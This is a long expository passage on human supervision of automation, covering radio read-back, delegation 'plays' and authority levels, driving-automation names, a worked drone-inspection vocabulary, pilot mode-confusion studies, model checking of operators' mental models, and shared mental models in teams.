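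That class exposes a disagreement about what counts as a correct read-back. In another example from *SCOPE*, the controller told a pilot to descend on the glide path "when established on the localizer", the radio beam that marks the line of the runway. The pilot answered "established on the localizer and glide path". *SCOPE* counts this as correct because it contains the essential information, but it might well count as a dropped condition under the rules in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*. The people who build the monitors have to decide which words are essential to the meaning, even in a trade that has used standard phrases for decades.

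Controllers often depart from the prescribed wording. Veronika Prinzo analysed nine hours of recordings from three American approach-control facilities (summarised in Flight Safety Foundation, 1997). Of 2,500 units of controllers' speech, 40 per cent contained at least one communication error, often a missing key word. Most of these errors probably did no harm, since pilots can fill in a missing "knots" or "heading" from context.

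Wrong read-backs are much rarer. In American recordings from the 1990s, pilots made a mistake in at most one per cent of read-backs, and controllers left about 40 per cent of those mistakes uncorrected. So at most about four read-backs in a thousand contained an uncorrected mistake. In later recordings from approach control, 6 per cent of read-backs were wrong and 92 per cent of those went uncorrected, but differences in how researchers counted may explain much of the gap.

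Read-back can fail when either person hears what they expect. A pilot may hear the clearance she expected instead of the one the controller gave, and the controller may then mishear her reply as the clearance he gave. Read-back also can't catch the sender's own mistake. If the operator types "upper 14" when she meant "lower 14", the console will correctly repeat "upper 14". The highlighted flange on the map gives her a better chance of noticing the error.

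Many seafarers also have to work in a second language. The International Maritime Organization's Standard Marine Communication Phrases, adopted in 2001, advise against words such as "may" and "can", because "you may enter" could give permission or describe a possibility. A speaker can also begin with a marker for the kind of message, such as "question", "warning", "advice" or "instruction". The markers "advice" and "instruction" show the listener how much authority the sender claims, which might not be clear from the rest of the sentence. The listener either says she will do it, repeating the content in full, or says she cannot.

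### Plays that both sides can expand

Radio phrases mostly cover one manoeuvre at a time, but someone who directs several vehicles needs words for larger pieces of work. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed the Playbook, which takes its name from team sports, where a captain calls a named play and each player knows what to do. The National Academies define a playbook as a set of templates for the automation's behaviour that people know to be effective for particular goals. They place it between programming every parameter of a task and giving the system only a high-level goal.

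The short name works because both sides know which tasks it stands for. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* argues that delegation needs a hierarchical model of the task that supervisor and subordinate share. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, describes a play named "Overfly", which sends an aircraft near a target to take pictures. Its parts are getting an aircraft into the air, flying to the target, photographing it and withdrawing. Flying to the target is itself divided into a series of flights between waypoints. The operator can order the whole play or one of its parts, or set every waypoint herself.

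A play is more useful than an ordinary name because the operator can change part of it. If a drone operator wants an unusual angle on a flange, she can open "close pass", change the approach and leave the rest alone. But the play helps only if she knows what is inside it. If she forgets that a close pass ends with a return to the route, she will expect the drone to be hovering at the flange after it has left.

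Miller separates three things that people often combine into a single "level of automation": how large a task the automation takes on, how much authority it has to decide, and which resources it may use. A traveller who asks an assistant to "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" has delegated a large task, but may still insist on approving each booking or set a limit of 100 dollars. Early versions of the Playbook mainly varied the size of the task, so Miller proposed seven terms for authority. The right-hand column below applies these terms to the drones.

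| Miller's term | What the subordinate may do | Applied to a close pass |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Decide and act without reporting | The software sends a drone whenever it finds a mark |
| Inform | Decide and act, but report it | The console lists the passes it has made |
| Override | Decide and act unless the supervisor steps in | The console announces the pass and the operator can stop it |
| Approval | Make a plan and wait | The drone waits until she accepts the route |
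| Recommend | Suggest a plan, with the supervisor deciding who carries it out | The software suggests a pass and she may fly it herself |
| Monitor | Comment on the supervisor's own plan | She plans the pass and the software warns her about wind |
| None | Nothing | She plans and flies the pass without help |

The operator can give the software different authority for different parts of one play. For example, the software might have full authority to fly to the flange but need approval for the last two metres. Miller also points out that with "override", the supervisor may not intervene in time, and a late intervention may itself make the system unstable. On the drone console, "override" would need a stated delay, say ten seconds, before the drone starts its approach.

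Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested whether plays improve performance in a simulated game of capture the flag, in which people supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Plays raised the success rate and shortened missions when people could not predict whether the opponents would attack or defend. People did best when they could mix plays with manual control, although they reported slightly more workload. In a further experiment that compared eight interfaces, flexible ones helped people who supervised four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight robots.

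The results were weaker when pairs of people shared a group of drones. In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018), six pairs of young men who regularly played video games shared three or five simulated drones. They had to mark civilian vehicles, track military ones, fire on those that became armed, and answer messages. They used manual control, a set of camera aids, and three plays in turn.

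| Measure | Manual control | Plays |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, as a share of the maximum | 0.616 | 0.662 |
| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 58.3% | 66.2% |
| Time to fire on a target in the urban area | 64.5 seconds | 33.1 seconds |
| Messages answered | 64.4% | 54.8% |

The overall score with plays did not differ significantly from the score with manual control, although the paper's abstract describes performance with plays as better overall. With plays, participants were significantly better at marking vehicles and significantly worse at answering messages. Workload ratings did not differ. With only twelve participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size. The camera aids lowered the overall score to 0.475, so giving people more functions can make them worse at the job.

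Plays have also worked at a much larger scale, where manual control isn't an option. In field exercises for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, one commander directed a swarm of robots through a virtual reality interface. According to Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the commander selected a play and made minor adjustments to it. However, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) reports that estimates of the commander's workload frequently crossed the threshold for overload.

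A larger swarm may need a different vocabulary as well as a shorter one. In *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency* (2019), Scali and Macredie imagine a software navigator that gives a human pilot the exact position of every place to visit. When there are too many places, it instead describes how densely they lie across the map and gives an exact position only for the next one. This is a hypothesis to test, and it depends on the pilot having practised with both sets of terms and on the navigator making the switch obvious. Otherwise the switch would create a new form of mode confusion, in which the pilot mistakes a description of an area for a precise instruction.

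### Names for driving automation

Drivers encounter the terms used for automation with far less training than pilots have. Some of these terms come from engineers and some from marketing departments. SAE International, which sets standards for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drive |
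| 1 | Helps with steering or speed | Drive and supervise |
| 2 | Helps with steering and speed | Supervise at all times |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | Take over when it asks |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions without needing a person to take over | Nothing while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes who has to watch the road, which is easy to miss because the names are consecutive numbers. A level also describes a feature in use, though people tend to apply it to the whole car. A car with a Level 2 feature is at Level 0 as soon as the driver switches it off.

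Most drivers see a brand name instead of a level. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported a survey of about 2,000 drivers. It gave them only the names of five Level 2 systems and asked what they thought they could safely do while using them. For "Autopilot", Tesla's name, 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought a nap would be acceptable with "Autopilot", compared with three per cent for the others.

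These answers show what a name suggests to people who know nothing else about the system. Owners may get a more accurate idea from the manual or the car's warnings, but the differences between the answers came from the names alone. "Autopilot" is a reasonable name in aviation, where a trained pilot keeps supervising the aircraft, but a driver may know the word only from films. Tesla has since added "(Supervised)" to the name of its more capable system, "Full Self-Driving", which at least makes the driver's task clear, although it fits poorly with "Full".

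Neither level numbers nor brand names do well on the three tests. "Level 2" has one meaning among engineers, and the car can detect whether the feature is on, but a driver can't tell from the number what to do. A brand name may suggest the wrong action, and it can stay the same for years while software updates change what the car can do. A plain phrase such as "steering assist on, watch the road" would probably serve the driver better than either.

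### A vocabulary for the drones

The following invented vocabulary covers all eight kinds of word. The numbers are placeholders that the plant would have to set and test.

| Term | Meaning | What the system checks | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper 14 | Flange 14 on the upper deck | The flange is in the register, and the drone can read its tag | Confirms the highlighted flange on the map |
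| Keep-out | The space within two metres of any pipe or cable on the plant's hazard list | Distance from the drone's rotor tips to the nearest listed item | Checks the date of the list, and asks the shift supervisor for any exception |
| On route | The drone is flying its planned round | Flight mode, and distance from the planned path | Leaves it alone or gives an order |
| Hover | The drone stays at one point until the next order or until battery reserve | Position within half a metre, and charge above 30 per cent | Gives the next order before the charge runs down |
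| Close pass | Fly to just outside the keep-out, take six pictures, return to the route | Distance, number of usable pictures, return to the route | Approves the approach, then compares the result with what she expected |
| Likely mark | Inspectors confirmed at least eight in ten comparable marks by this version of the detector | The detector's score, and the inspectors' results for that score | Asks for an inspector |
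| No mark | The picture is usable and the detector found nothing above its threshold | Picture quality, and the detector's score | Logs "no mark", and does not write "no corrosion" |
| No reading | The picture is too dark, wet or blurred to judge | Picture quality | Repeats the pass or sends a person |
| You have control | The operator is about to steer the drone by hand | She has answered "I have control" | Answers, and steers until she hands it back |
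| Which one? | More than one object or action fits the order | Number of matches in the register | Picks one |
| Unable | The software has matched the order but a limit prevents it | Wind, battery or keep-out, whichever applies | Changes the order or waits |
| Changed | The detector or flight software is newer than the version she last checked | Version letters | Tests it on reference pictures before she relies on "no mark" |

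Several entries split a term that the plant had used loosely. "Hover" replaces "hold position", and "no mark" and "no reading" replace the log entry "clear". "No mark" keeps the operator from claiming more than the detector can support. She may still read it as "no corrosion" when she is tired, so the plant would have to train operators on the distinction as well as print it.

The vocabulary is least reliable when it describes the detector's learned behaviour, because the detector is retrained every week. The term "likely mark" depends on a count of inspectors' decisions. Suppose the inspectors review 20 marks between weekly retrainings and confirm 16. That is 80 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. By the time they have reviewed another 20, the plant is using a new version. The plant could instead test each version on several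 hundred old pictures, which would give a more reliable figure, provided the old pictures still resemble the new ones.

"No mark" can come to cover different flanges even though its definition stays the same. Once the detector has learned to ignore light surface rust, a picture of a rusty flange can pass every check in the table and produce "no mark". "Changed" is a warning to the operator that this might have happened. To find out whether it did, she has to use the reference pictures, which must include some surface rust.

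### Fixed commands and free speech

A controlled vocabulary takes effort to learn, and an operator under pressure may not remember the right term. One prototype control station of the 2010s let operators call plays by voice, touch or mouse. Its speech recogniser had a 322-word vocabulary and got about 23 per cent of words wrong, even when operators kept to the permitted phrases. In trials with twelve simulated vehicles, eight operators called only three of 388 plays by voice. They complained about the rigid phrasing as well as the errors. But they mostly chose to speak when asking the system questions, such as which vehicle could reach a place soonest.

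Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, and language models can now interpret sentences that no designer anticipated. Operators no longer need to put as much effort into phrasing an order, but they may assume that the drones can carry out any order they can phrase. Current designs therefore tend to translate free speech into a restricted set of commands.

*Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* (De Cubber and Doroftei, 2026) describes software that turns an operator's sentence, such as "send two drones to patrol the perimeter", into a structured record with a type of task, a place or time, and any limits the operator stated. The software can choose only from task types its designers have defined, and it should avoid assumptions the operator did not express. It then breaks the task into standard steps, checks them against possible collisions,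 no-fly areas and each drone's abilities, and summarises the planned actions before the drones carry them out.

At the gas plant, the operator might say "have another look at the rusty flange by the ladder, but don't get too near". The console would display "close pass, upper 14, outside keep-out". From this she can see that the software has picked the right flange and has turned "too near" into the standard two metres. If she was worried about a scaffold that isn't on the hazard list, she can say so at this point.

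The display helps the operator only if she knows what "close pass" and "keep-out" mean. Speaking in her own words means she need not recall the terms, but she must still recognise them and understand them well enough to spot a mistake. De Cubber and Doroftei acknowledge a related trade-off, in which a more expressive interface needs more complicated interpretation and may become less predictable. Their paper is conceptual and reports no trials, so it does not show how often the software would misread an order or how often operators would notice.

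They may not always notice. Students in a study by Tatasciore and colleagues missed many of an aid's mistakes even when it showed how it worked. A confirmation step can also delay a correct order. In the trials with the prototype control station, two operators who called plays by voice did not confirm them immediately, and those plays took an average of 14 minutes to complete.

For the drones, it is probably best to let the operator speak freely, show every order in fixed terms before a drone moves, and require confirmation only when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. Urgent orders should bypass the language model, which adds delay and might misread them, so "stop" should have its own button. When the maker replaces the language model, a sentence that used to produce a close pass may produce something else, but the button will work as before unless someone changes the flight software.

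### Words that builders and researchers use differently

The people who design the system also have vocabulary problems. In *A Taxonomy for Improving Dialog*, Hooper, Duffy and colleagues (2015) found that developers of autonomous agents and interface designers shared few terms, and meant different things by those they did share. As a result, interface designers may request features that developers consider infeasible, and developers may build agents that can't supply the information an interface needs to show.

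Hooper and colleagues propose four common terms. "Agility" is an agent's ability to respond quickly and effectively to new inputs, and "directability" means much the same as it does in coactive design. "Observability" is how well an observer can determine the agent's state from its outputs, while "transparency" concerns why or how the agent came to be in that state. These definitions don't match the rest of the field. The model by Chen and colleagues includes an agent's current state and goals in the first level of transparency, whereas Hooper and colleagues would count the state as part of observability. A drone designer who asks for "more transparency" could therefore get a better status display or an explanation of the route, depending on which definition the developer uses.

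They also grade each quality from "none" to "complete" (or "high" for agility), and concede that people will grade differently. One person may call an agent completely transparent if she knows it avoids obstacles, while another may need to know the algorithm. The grades may help two teams start a discussion, but they don't have a single meaning until the teams agree on what the operator has to know.

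"Trust" causes more confusion because the word is so familiar. The National Academies define it as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) argues that engineers tend to reduce trust to reliability, which they can build and measure, whereas social scientists take it to involve a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. Experiments can mix the two senses. The paper discusses a finding that people reported more trust in a robot they controlled, and questions what this means if trust is a willingness to be vulnerable without control.

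The paper recommends replacing "trust calibration" with "reliance calibration", which compares how reliable a person thinks the system is with how reliable it has proved to be. The new term doesn't cover whether the maker would tell an operator about a fault, which she may also care about, but the plant can measure what it does cover. If the operator expects the detector to find nine out of ten corroded flanges and it finds seven in a test, she is relying on it too much. The plant has to repeat the test after each retraining, because retraining may change the detector's success rate without changing her expectation.

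## Checking the operator's model against the machine

The plant can check the operator's beliefs about the drones' modes much as it checks her reliance on the detector, by comparing what she expects after each order with what the flight software will do. This can reveal where a design makes her likely to mistake one mode for another, an error called mode confusion. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, treats mode confusion as a rich source of "automation surprises", a wider term for cases in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect.

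### What pilots got wrong

Much of the evidence comes from airliners with a flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route. These systems give pilots a choice of modes for nearly everything, including at least five ways to change altitude. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked 20 airline pilots to fly a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had flown the type in service, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the second pilot and the air traffic controller, and an observer noted what each pilot did. The researchers included events to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge and asked them questions when the workload was low.

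| What the pilots had to do or explain | Result |
|---|---|
| Routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern | Fewer than 6 of 20 had any difficulty |
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main mode indications during the takeoff run | 5 named both |
| Say at what height the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew |
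| Leave the automatic approach mode once it has locked on to the runway's radio beams | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
| Start an automatic approach | 8 engaged the mode without first lowering the selected altitude, so the aircraft did not descend |

The autothrottle controls engine power. Below 64 knots on the takeoff run, it pushes the throttle levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so a pilot who aborts at 40 knots has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out this step, and three of them realised their mistake when the researchers asked about it directly. Four pilots included it, but one of them thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen if the autothrottle stayed connected.

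Experience helped on some tasks. At least once, five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots entered a new target and forgot to activate the mode that would use it. But the groups differed greatly on only three tasks, even though the experienced pilots averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits of this kind. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots rely on a few familiar modes, seldom meet situations that would expose gaps in their knowledge, and receive little feedback from the displays.

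These figures show that pilots can handle routine work well while holding a wrong model of the machine. In one event, the simulator lost the radio beam that guides the descent, and the matching symbols vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The figures don't show how often pilots make such errors on ordinary flights, because the scenario was designed to find weak points, the pilots were volunteers, and several results come from what they said they would do.

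Earlier research on mode errors mostly concerned devices such as word processors, which change mode only when the user tells them to. A flight management system also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or gets too slow. Sarter and Woods therefore argue that pilots need "mode awareness", the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. To check whether a design makes this possible, an engineer can start by writing down both the machine's behavior and the operator's model of it.

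### Running two models together

Around 2000, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a formal method for checking the operator's model against the machine. They describe the machine as a set of states, with transitions that take it from one state to another when particular events occur. An event can be an order from the operator or something automatic, such as a falling battery charge. The operator's model is a smaller machine of the same kind, built from the display and the training material. The engineer starts both in matching states, gives them the same events, and checks after each event whether they still match.

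Suppose the drones' flight software has four states, not counting takeoff and landing. A dash means the event has no effect or cannot happen.

| State of the drone | Operator orders "hold" | Operator orders "resume" | Charge falls below 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting | Hovering, enough charge | – | Returning |
| Hovering, enough charge | – | Inspecting | Hovering, too little charge |
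| Hovering, too little charge | – | Returning | – |
| Returning | Hovering, too little charge | – | – |

An early version of the console displays only "inspect", "hold" and "return". "Hold" covers both kinds of hovering. In training, the operator learned that "resume" ends a hold and sends the drone back to its inspection. She orders a drone to hold, and it hovers with plenty of charge. At this point, her model matches the machine. While she deals with another drone, the charge falls below 30 per cent. The console still correctly displays "hold". She then orders "resume" and expects an inspection, but the drone flies home.

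Degani and Heymann call this result an error state, in which the operator's model places the machine in one condition while it is in another. Their method also looks for two other mismatches. In a blocking state, the machine can make a transition that is missing from the operator's model, so the joint run can't continue. In an augmenting state, the operator's model contains a transition that the machine can't make.

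The cockpit study contains examples of both blocking and augmenting states. Pilots who forgot the autothrottle were in a blocking state, because their model had no transition in which the levers move forward again. Six pilots thought they could leave the approach mode by pressing its key again, which is an augmenting state because the key does nothing once the aircraft has captured both beams. This mistake would be a nuisance on a quiet approach but dangerous if a controller had just ordered a turn to avoid another aircraft.

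The plant might try to remove the drone's error state by rewriting the manual to say that "resume" leads to inspection or return. The operator would no longer believe anything false, but she still could not tell which of the two would happen. A useful model has to give her one prediction for each order, and training on the words alone cannot give her such a model while "hold" is the only word for hovering.

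### Searching every sequence

An engineer can check a four-state drone by hand, but with more states there are too many sequences of events to follow. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu point out in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that unexpected interactions between the parts of a system also make its failures hard to anticipate. In model checking, a program explores every combination of states the system can reach and reports any sequence that breaks a stated condition.

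Rushby applied it to an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions in DC-9 and MD-88 aircraft. A controller had cleared one crew to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's "capture", the function that stops a climb at the chosen height. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and disarmed the capture because the levelling mode had taken over. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of the levelling mode, and with the capture disarmed, nothing was left to stop the climb at 5,000 feet. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, which the captain explained by saying, "Oops, it didn't arm."

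Rushby's version of the mental model is simple: once the pilot arms the capture, it stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude, unless the pilot disarms it. Let *m* be true when the pilot believes the capture is armed, *a* when it really is, and *c* when the autopilot is in its levelling mode. The aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude if either *a* or *c* is true, so the model fits the machine as long as

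*m* = (*a* or *c*).

The program found a sequence that breaks this condition in about a quarter of a second, on a computer of the late 1990s.

| Event | *m* | *a* | *c* | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | false | false | false | Yes |
| Pilot arms the capture | true | true | false | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | true | false | true | Yes |
| Pilot selects a rate of climb | true | false | false | No |

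This sequence reduces the captain's mistake to three events. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the flaw by examining a formal description by hand, and had proposed a repair that kept the capture armed until the aircraft held its altitude. When Rushby made that change in his model and reran the search, it found a new mismatch. If the pilot told the aircraft to hold its current height during the climb, the repaired autopilot disarmed the capture, while the mental model still had it armed. He undid that part of the repair, and the next search found that pressing the capture button a second time during the levelling phase disarmed the capture without stopping the aircraft from levelling off. The search finished without an error only after he made the autopilot ignore the button in that phase.

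Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals, but the sequence still shows why engineers should repeat the whole check after every repair, however small. Most of the effort goes into describing the system. Once he had described it, Rushby could change the model and repeat the search within minutes.

He also tested a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse her belief about the capture at any moment, which produced many errors. He then added a light that was on whenever the capture was armed, and had the pilot correct her belief from the light before each action. With the light, none of her actions led to a surprise. So a display can make up for poor memory, as long as the operator looks at it before acting. The method can't show whether a busy pilot would look, because it leaves out attention and the difficulty of recalling the right model.

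A more basic objection is that nobody can directly observe a pilot's mental model. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, reply that one person's model would give very specific information, and that a designer learns more from a generic one. If a reasonable reading of the manual leads to a surprise, some pilots will probably meet it. This seems right for finding faults, but a search that finds none shows only that one plausible model fits a simplified description of the machine, and real pilots may hold other models. Rushby says he doesn't know whether his description matches the real autopilot, and presents the method as a way to look for faults rather than to prove that there are none.

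He sees it as an addition to tests with real pilots. Test pilots behave more like other pilots than a few lines of code do, but they can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. In the design of computer hardware and communication protocols, searching a simplified model completely generally finds more faults than testing part of the real thing. The same may well be true of cockpits, but these examples are too small to settle the question.

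### The fewest words that are enough

The joint run shows that "hold" is a bad word, but not how many words the console needs. Giving every state of the software its own name would be safe but burden the operator with distinctions she doesn't need. Heymann and Degani use a reduction step to find the smallest set of names that still lets her predict what the machine will do.

The designers begin by sorting the states according to what the operator has to tell apart. Two states may then share a name only if they meet both of these conditions:

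- They require the same distinctions of the operator, so she never needs to know which of the two the drone is in.
- Every event leads from them to the same state, or to states that also share a name.

The second condition refers to itself, so the engineer applies it by elimination. She lists all pairs of states and crosses out those that the operator has to tell apart. Then she crosses out any pair that some event sends to a pair already crossed out, and repeats this step until a full pass removes nothing more. The two states in each remaining pair can share a name.

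The step can merge states as well as separate them. Suppose a hovering drone holds its position using satellite signals and switches to its camera if the signal fails. The software now has four hovering states, because each of the two charge levels has a satellite version and a camera version. Adding inspecting and returning makes six states and 15 pairs.

The operator has to tell inspecting, hovering and returning apart, which removes nine pairs of states. The remaining six pairs consist only of hovering states. Four of them combine a state with enough charge and a state with too little. "Resume" leads from the first to inspecting and from the second to returning, which the operator has to tell apart, so these four pairs are also removed. In each of the last two pairs, the states differ only in how the drone keeps its position. With enough charge, "resume" leads to inspecting whether the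 drone uses satellite or camera positioning. A fall in charge leads to two different states, but those also share a name, so the pair stays. The same reasoning keeps the pair with too little charge.

The result is four names for six states: "inspect", "hover", "battery reserve" and "return". Hovering needs two names, depending on the charge, while the positioning method needs none. The drone vocabulary uses the same two names in place of "hold". When the charge falls below 30 per cent, the console changes from "hover" to "battery reserve", and the operator can learn that "resume" makes the drone inspect when the console shows "hover" and return when it shows "battery reserve". A new joint run produces no mismatch.

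Which states need separate names depends on what the operator has to decide. If camera positioning lets a drone drift in fog, and the operator is supposed to move it away from the pipes when that happens, the satellite-positioning and camera-positioning states need different names even though every order has the same effect in both. There may also be more than one smallest vocabulary. When some events cannot happen in some states, state A may be able to share a name with B, and B with C, while A and C need different names. The designers then have to choose a grouping, ideally the one that operators find easier to learn. Rushby suggests that if even the simplest model that can track the machine has many states, the machine may be too complex for people to operate reliably.

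Two words are enough only if the operator has read the current one. The charge may fall below 30 per cent just as she presses "resume", too late for her to read the new word. The designers could show the destination on the button, as "resume inspection" or "resume return", and make the console require confirmation if the label changed less than two seconds before she pressed it.

### When the machine learns the threshold

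So far the threshold has been fixed at 30 per cent. Now suppose the software learns from past flights how much charge a drone needs to get home, and a cold month raises the threshold to 38 per cent. The states, the transitions and the result of the reduction do not change, because the description of the machine used only "enough" and "too little", not the number. The two words remain accurate if the console takes its threshold from the flight software.

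An operator who memorised the old threshold of 30 per cent sees a charge of 34 per cent and expects "resume" to send the drone back to its inspection. It flies home instead, because the threshold is now 38. If a hovering drone loses two percentage points of charge a minute, her rule is wrong for the four minutes it takes to fall from 38 to 30. A colleague who never learned a number and reads only the word makes no mistake. Training that teaches the exact threshold can therefore do harm once the threshold starts to change.

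During the same four minutes, the console can mislead everyone if it keeps its own copy of the old threshold. It will display "hover" at 34 per cent while the flight software treats the charge as too low. This could easily happen if different teams maintain the console and the flight software, and the operators could not discover the mismatch by reading the display more carefully.

Learning can also add a transition. Suppose a drone is hovering at 35 per cent, in battery reserve, when the software lowers the threshold from 38 to 32. The console correctly changes back to "hover", but the original table had no transition from battery reserve to hover. An operator who learned that a drone in battery reserve stays there until it lands now has a blocking state in her model. The plant can avoid this by applying new thresholds only after a drone has landed.

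A larger problem arises if learning changes what an order does. For example, operators might often send drones home after a long hover in strong wind, and the software might learn to treat "resume" as "return" whenever the wind is high. "Hover" would then cover two states in which "resume" does different things, as "hold" did. The plant would need a third word or, more simply, a rule that learning may adjust the threshold but not the meaning of an order.

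### What to check again after a change

Rushby proposes checking a pilot's mental model of one aircraft, such as the Airbus A320, against another aircraft, such as the A340. The differences would show what to emphasise when pilots convert between the two. The same method suits software updates. Experiments can measure how an update affects people's performance, but the plant can check the operators' existing model against the new software before any of them use it. How much of the check the plant has to repeat depends on what the update changed.

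| What changed | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A number, such as the battery threshold | Whether the console and the flight software use the same value, and whether any manual still quotes the old one |
| A state or transition in the flight software | The joint run of the operators' existing model against the new software, then the reduction |
| A word or light on the console | The joint run, including a forgetful operator who relies on the display |
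| What the operator has to decide | The reduction, because states that shared a name may now need separate ones |
| The learned detector | Its results on reference pictures |

The detector needs a different kind of check because it has no short list of states. Rushby calls it routine to search tens of millions of states one by one, and other techniques can handle far more. But a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. An engineer also can't write a rule to group these pictures into "corroded" and "not corroded", because the detector was built for lack of such a rule. Retraining can also change the detector's response to any picture, and there is no changed transition for an engineer to look up.

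Engineers can partly get round this by describing the detector as a component that may produce "mark", "no mark" or "no reading" at any time, and then checking the flight software and the console against every possible order of results. Rushby likewise lets his model include sequences that no real aircraft could fly. If such a loose description contains no surprise of the kind he is looking for, a stricter one won't either. The result therefore still holds after retraining, because the new detector can still produce only those three outputs. It covers what the drone does after "no mark", but not whether the flange is free of corrosion.

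Language models that interpret spoken orders raise the same difficulty, because the response can depend on the exact wording and on everything said before. The plant can check what happens once the console has turned a sentence into a fixed command such as "close pass", but it can test the step from sentence to command only by trying a large sample of sentences and counting the mistakes. More generally, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that people cannot precisely predict the behaviour of systems that learn in an open world over time, because these systems meet situations nobody listed in advance.

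Systems that do not learn can also be difficult to analyze with model checking. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* examines Tarom flight 381, in which an Airbus's automatic speed protection surprised the crew. The case was difficult to analyze with model checking alone, so the study added a simulation. For the drones, a simulation could test how quickly the charge falls in a headwind, which the table of states does not include.

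All these checks compare one person's model with one machine. Rushby suggests extending them to air traffic control, where a pilot and a controller may act on different models of the same situation. Even if each model passed its check against the aircraft, the pilot and controller could still expect different things of each other.

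## Shared mental models in human teams

A pilot and an air traffic controller can usually discover by talking that they expect different things of each other. But in 1990, the psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas observed that expert teams could often coordinate without communicating directly. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, explained this with the idea of a shared mental model. If team members have similar knowledge of the task and of each other, each can predict what the others will need and provide it before they ask.

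Suppose a storm is approaching the gas plant and the drones have to return early. An experienced operator sends them past the two doubtful flanges on the way back, because she knows the inspector will want pictures of both before the storm arrives. Expecting them, he has already set aside half an hour to look at the pictures. A new operator and inspector would have to arrange this by phone, and might not think to call.

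The idea was also meant to help with training, since a trainer who knows what expert teams have in common can try to teach it to new ones. Silence alone is poor evidence of a shared model. A team may be quiet because its members predict each other well, or because each wrongly assumes someone else is dealing with the problem.

### What team members need to share

Cannon-Bowers and her co-authors proposed that each team member has up to four models. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the plant.

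| Model | What it covers | What operator and inspector might both expect |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Procedures, possible outcomes and how to handle them | A doubtful mark gets a second pass before anyone climbs a ladder |
| Equipment | The technical systems and how they work | Pictures blur when a drone flies in a crosswind |
| Team | Teammates' habits, beliefs and personalities | The inspector distrusts pictures taken in low sun |
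| Team interaction | Roles, and how and how often people communicate | The operator phones about cracks but only logs rust |

Most later researchers combine the four models into two. The taskwork model covers the task and the equipment, and the teamwork model covers the team and how it interacts. This makes studies easier to run, but it works poorly for a system that changes. A software update can make everyone's model of the equipment wrong without affecting their knowledge of the procedures, and a single taskwork score would not separate the two.

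Around the time research on shared mental models began, other psychologists were studying transactive memory, Daniel Wegner's idea that people know different things and also know who knows what. For example, the operator can't judge how deep a patch of rust goes, but she knows that the inspector can. Richard Moreland and colleagues used the idea to explain why teams that trained together outperformed teams whose members trained separately.

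### Getting the models out of people's heads

Before comparing two people's mental models, a researcher has to put each into a form that others can examine, a step called elicitation. The most natural way is to watch people work, but the observer then has to infer beliefs from actions, and several beliefs can lead to the same action. An operator may order a second pass because she distrusts the detector, because the procedure requires it, or because she is tired and wants to be safe. Observers also have biases, and careless observation can disturb the work.

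Questionnaires are quicker and much easier to score. Their main weakness is that people can answer only what the researcher thought to ask, so an unusual belief may never come up. A question can also change the mental model it is supposed to measure. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* gives the example of asking an operator how trustworthy an AI is, which may make her more sceptical of it.

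A questionnaire can also show that two people know the same facts without showing how they connect them. Suppose the operator and the inspector both tick "true" for "the detector ignores light surface rust". When the console shows "no mark", the inspector thinks of rust that the detector has learned to ignore, while the operator thinks only that the flange is sound, so they will act differently.

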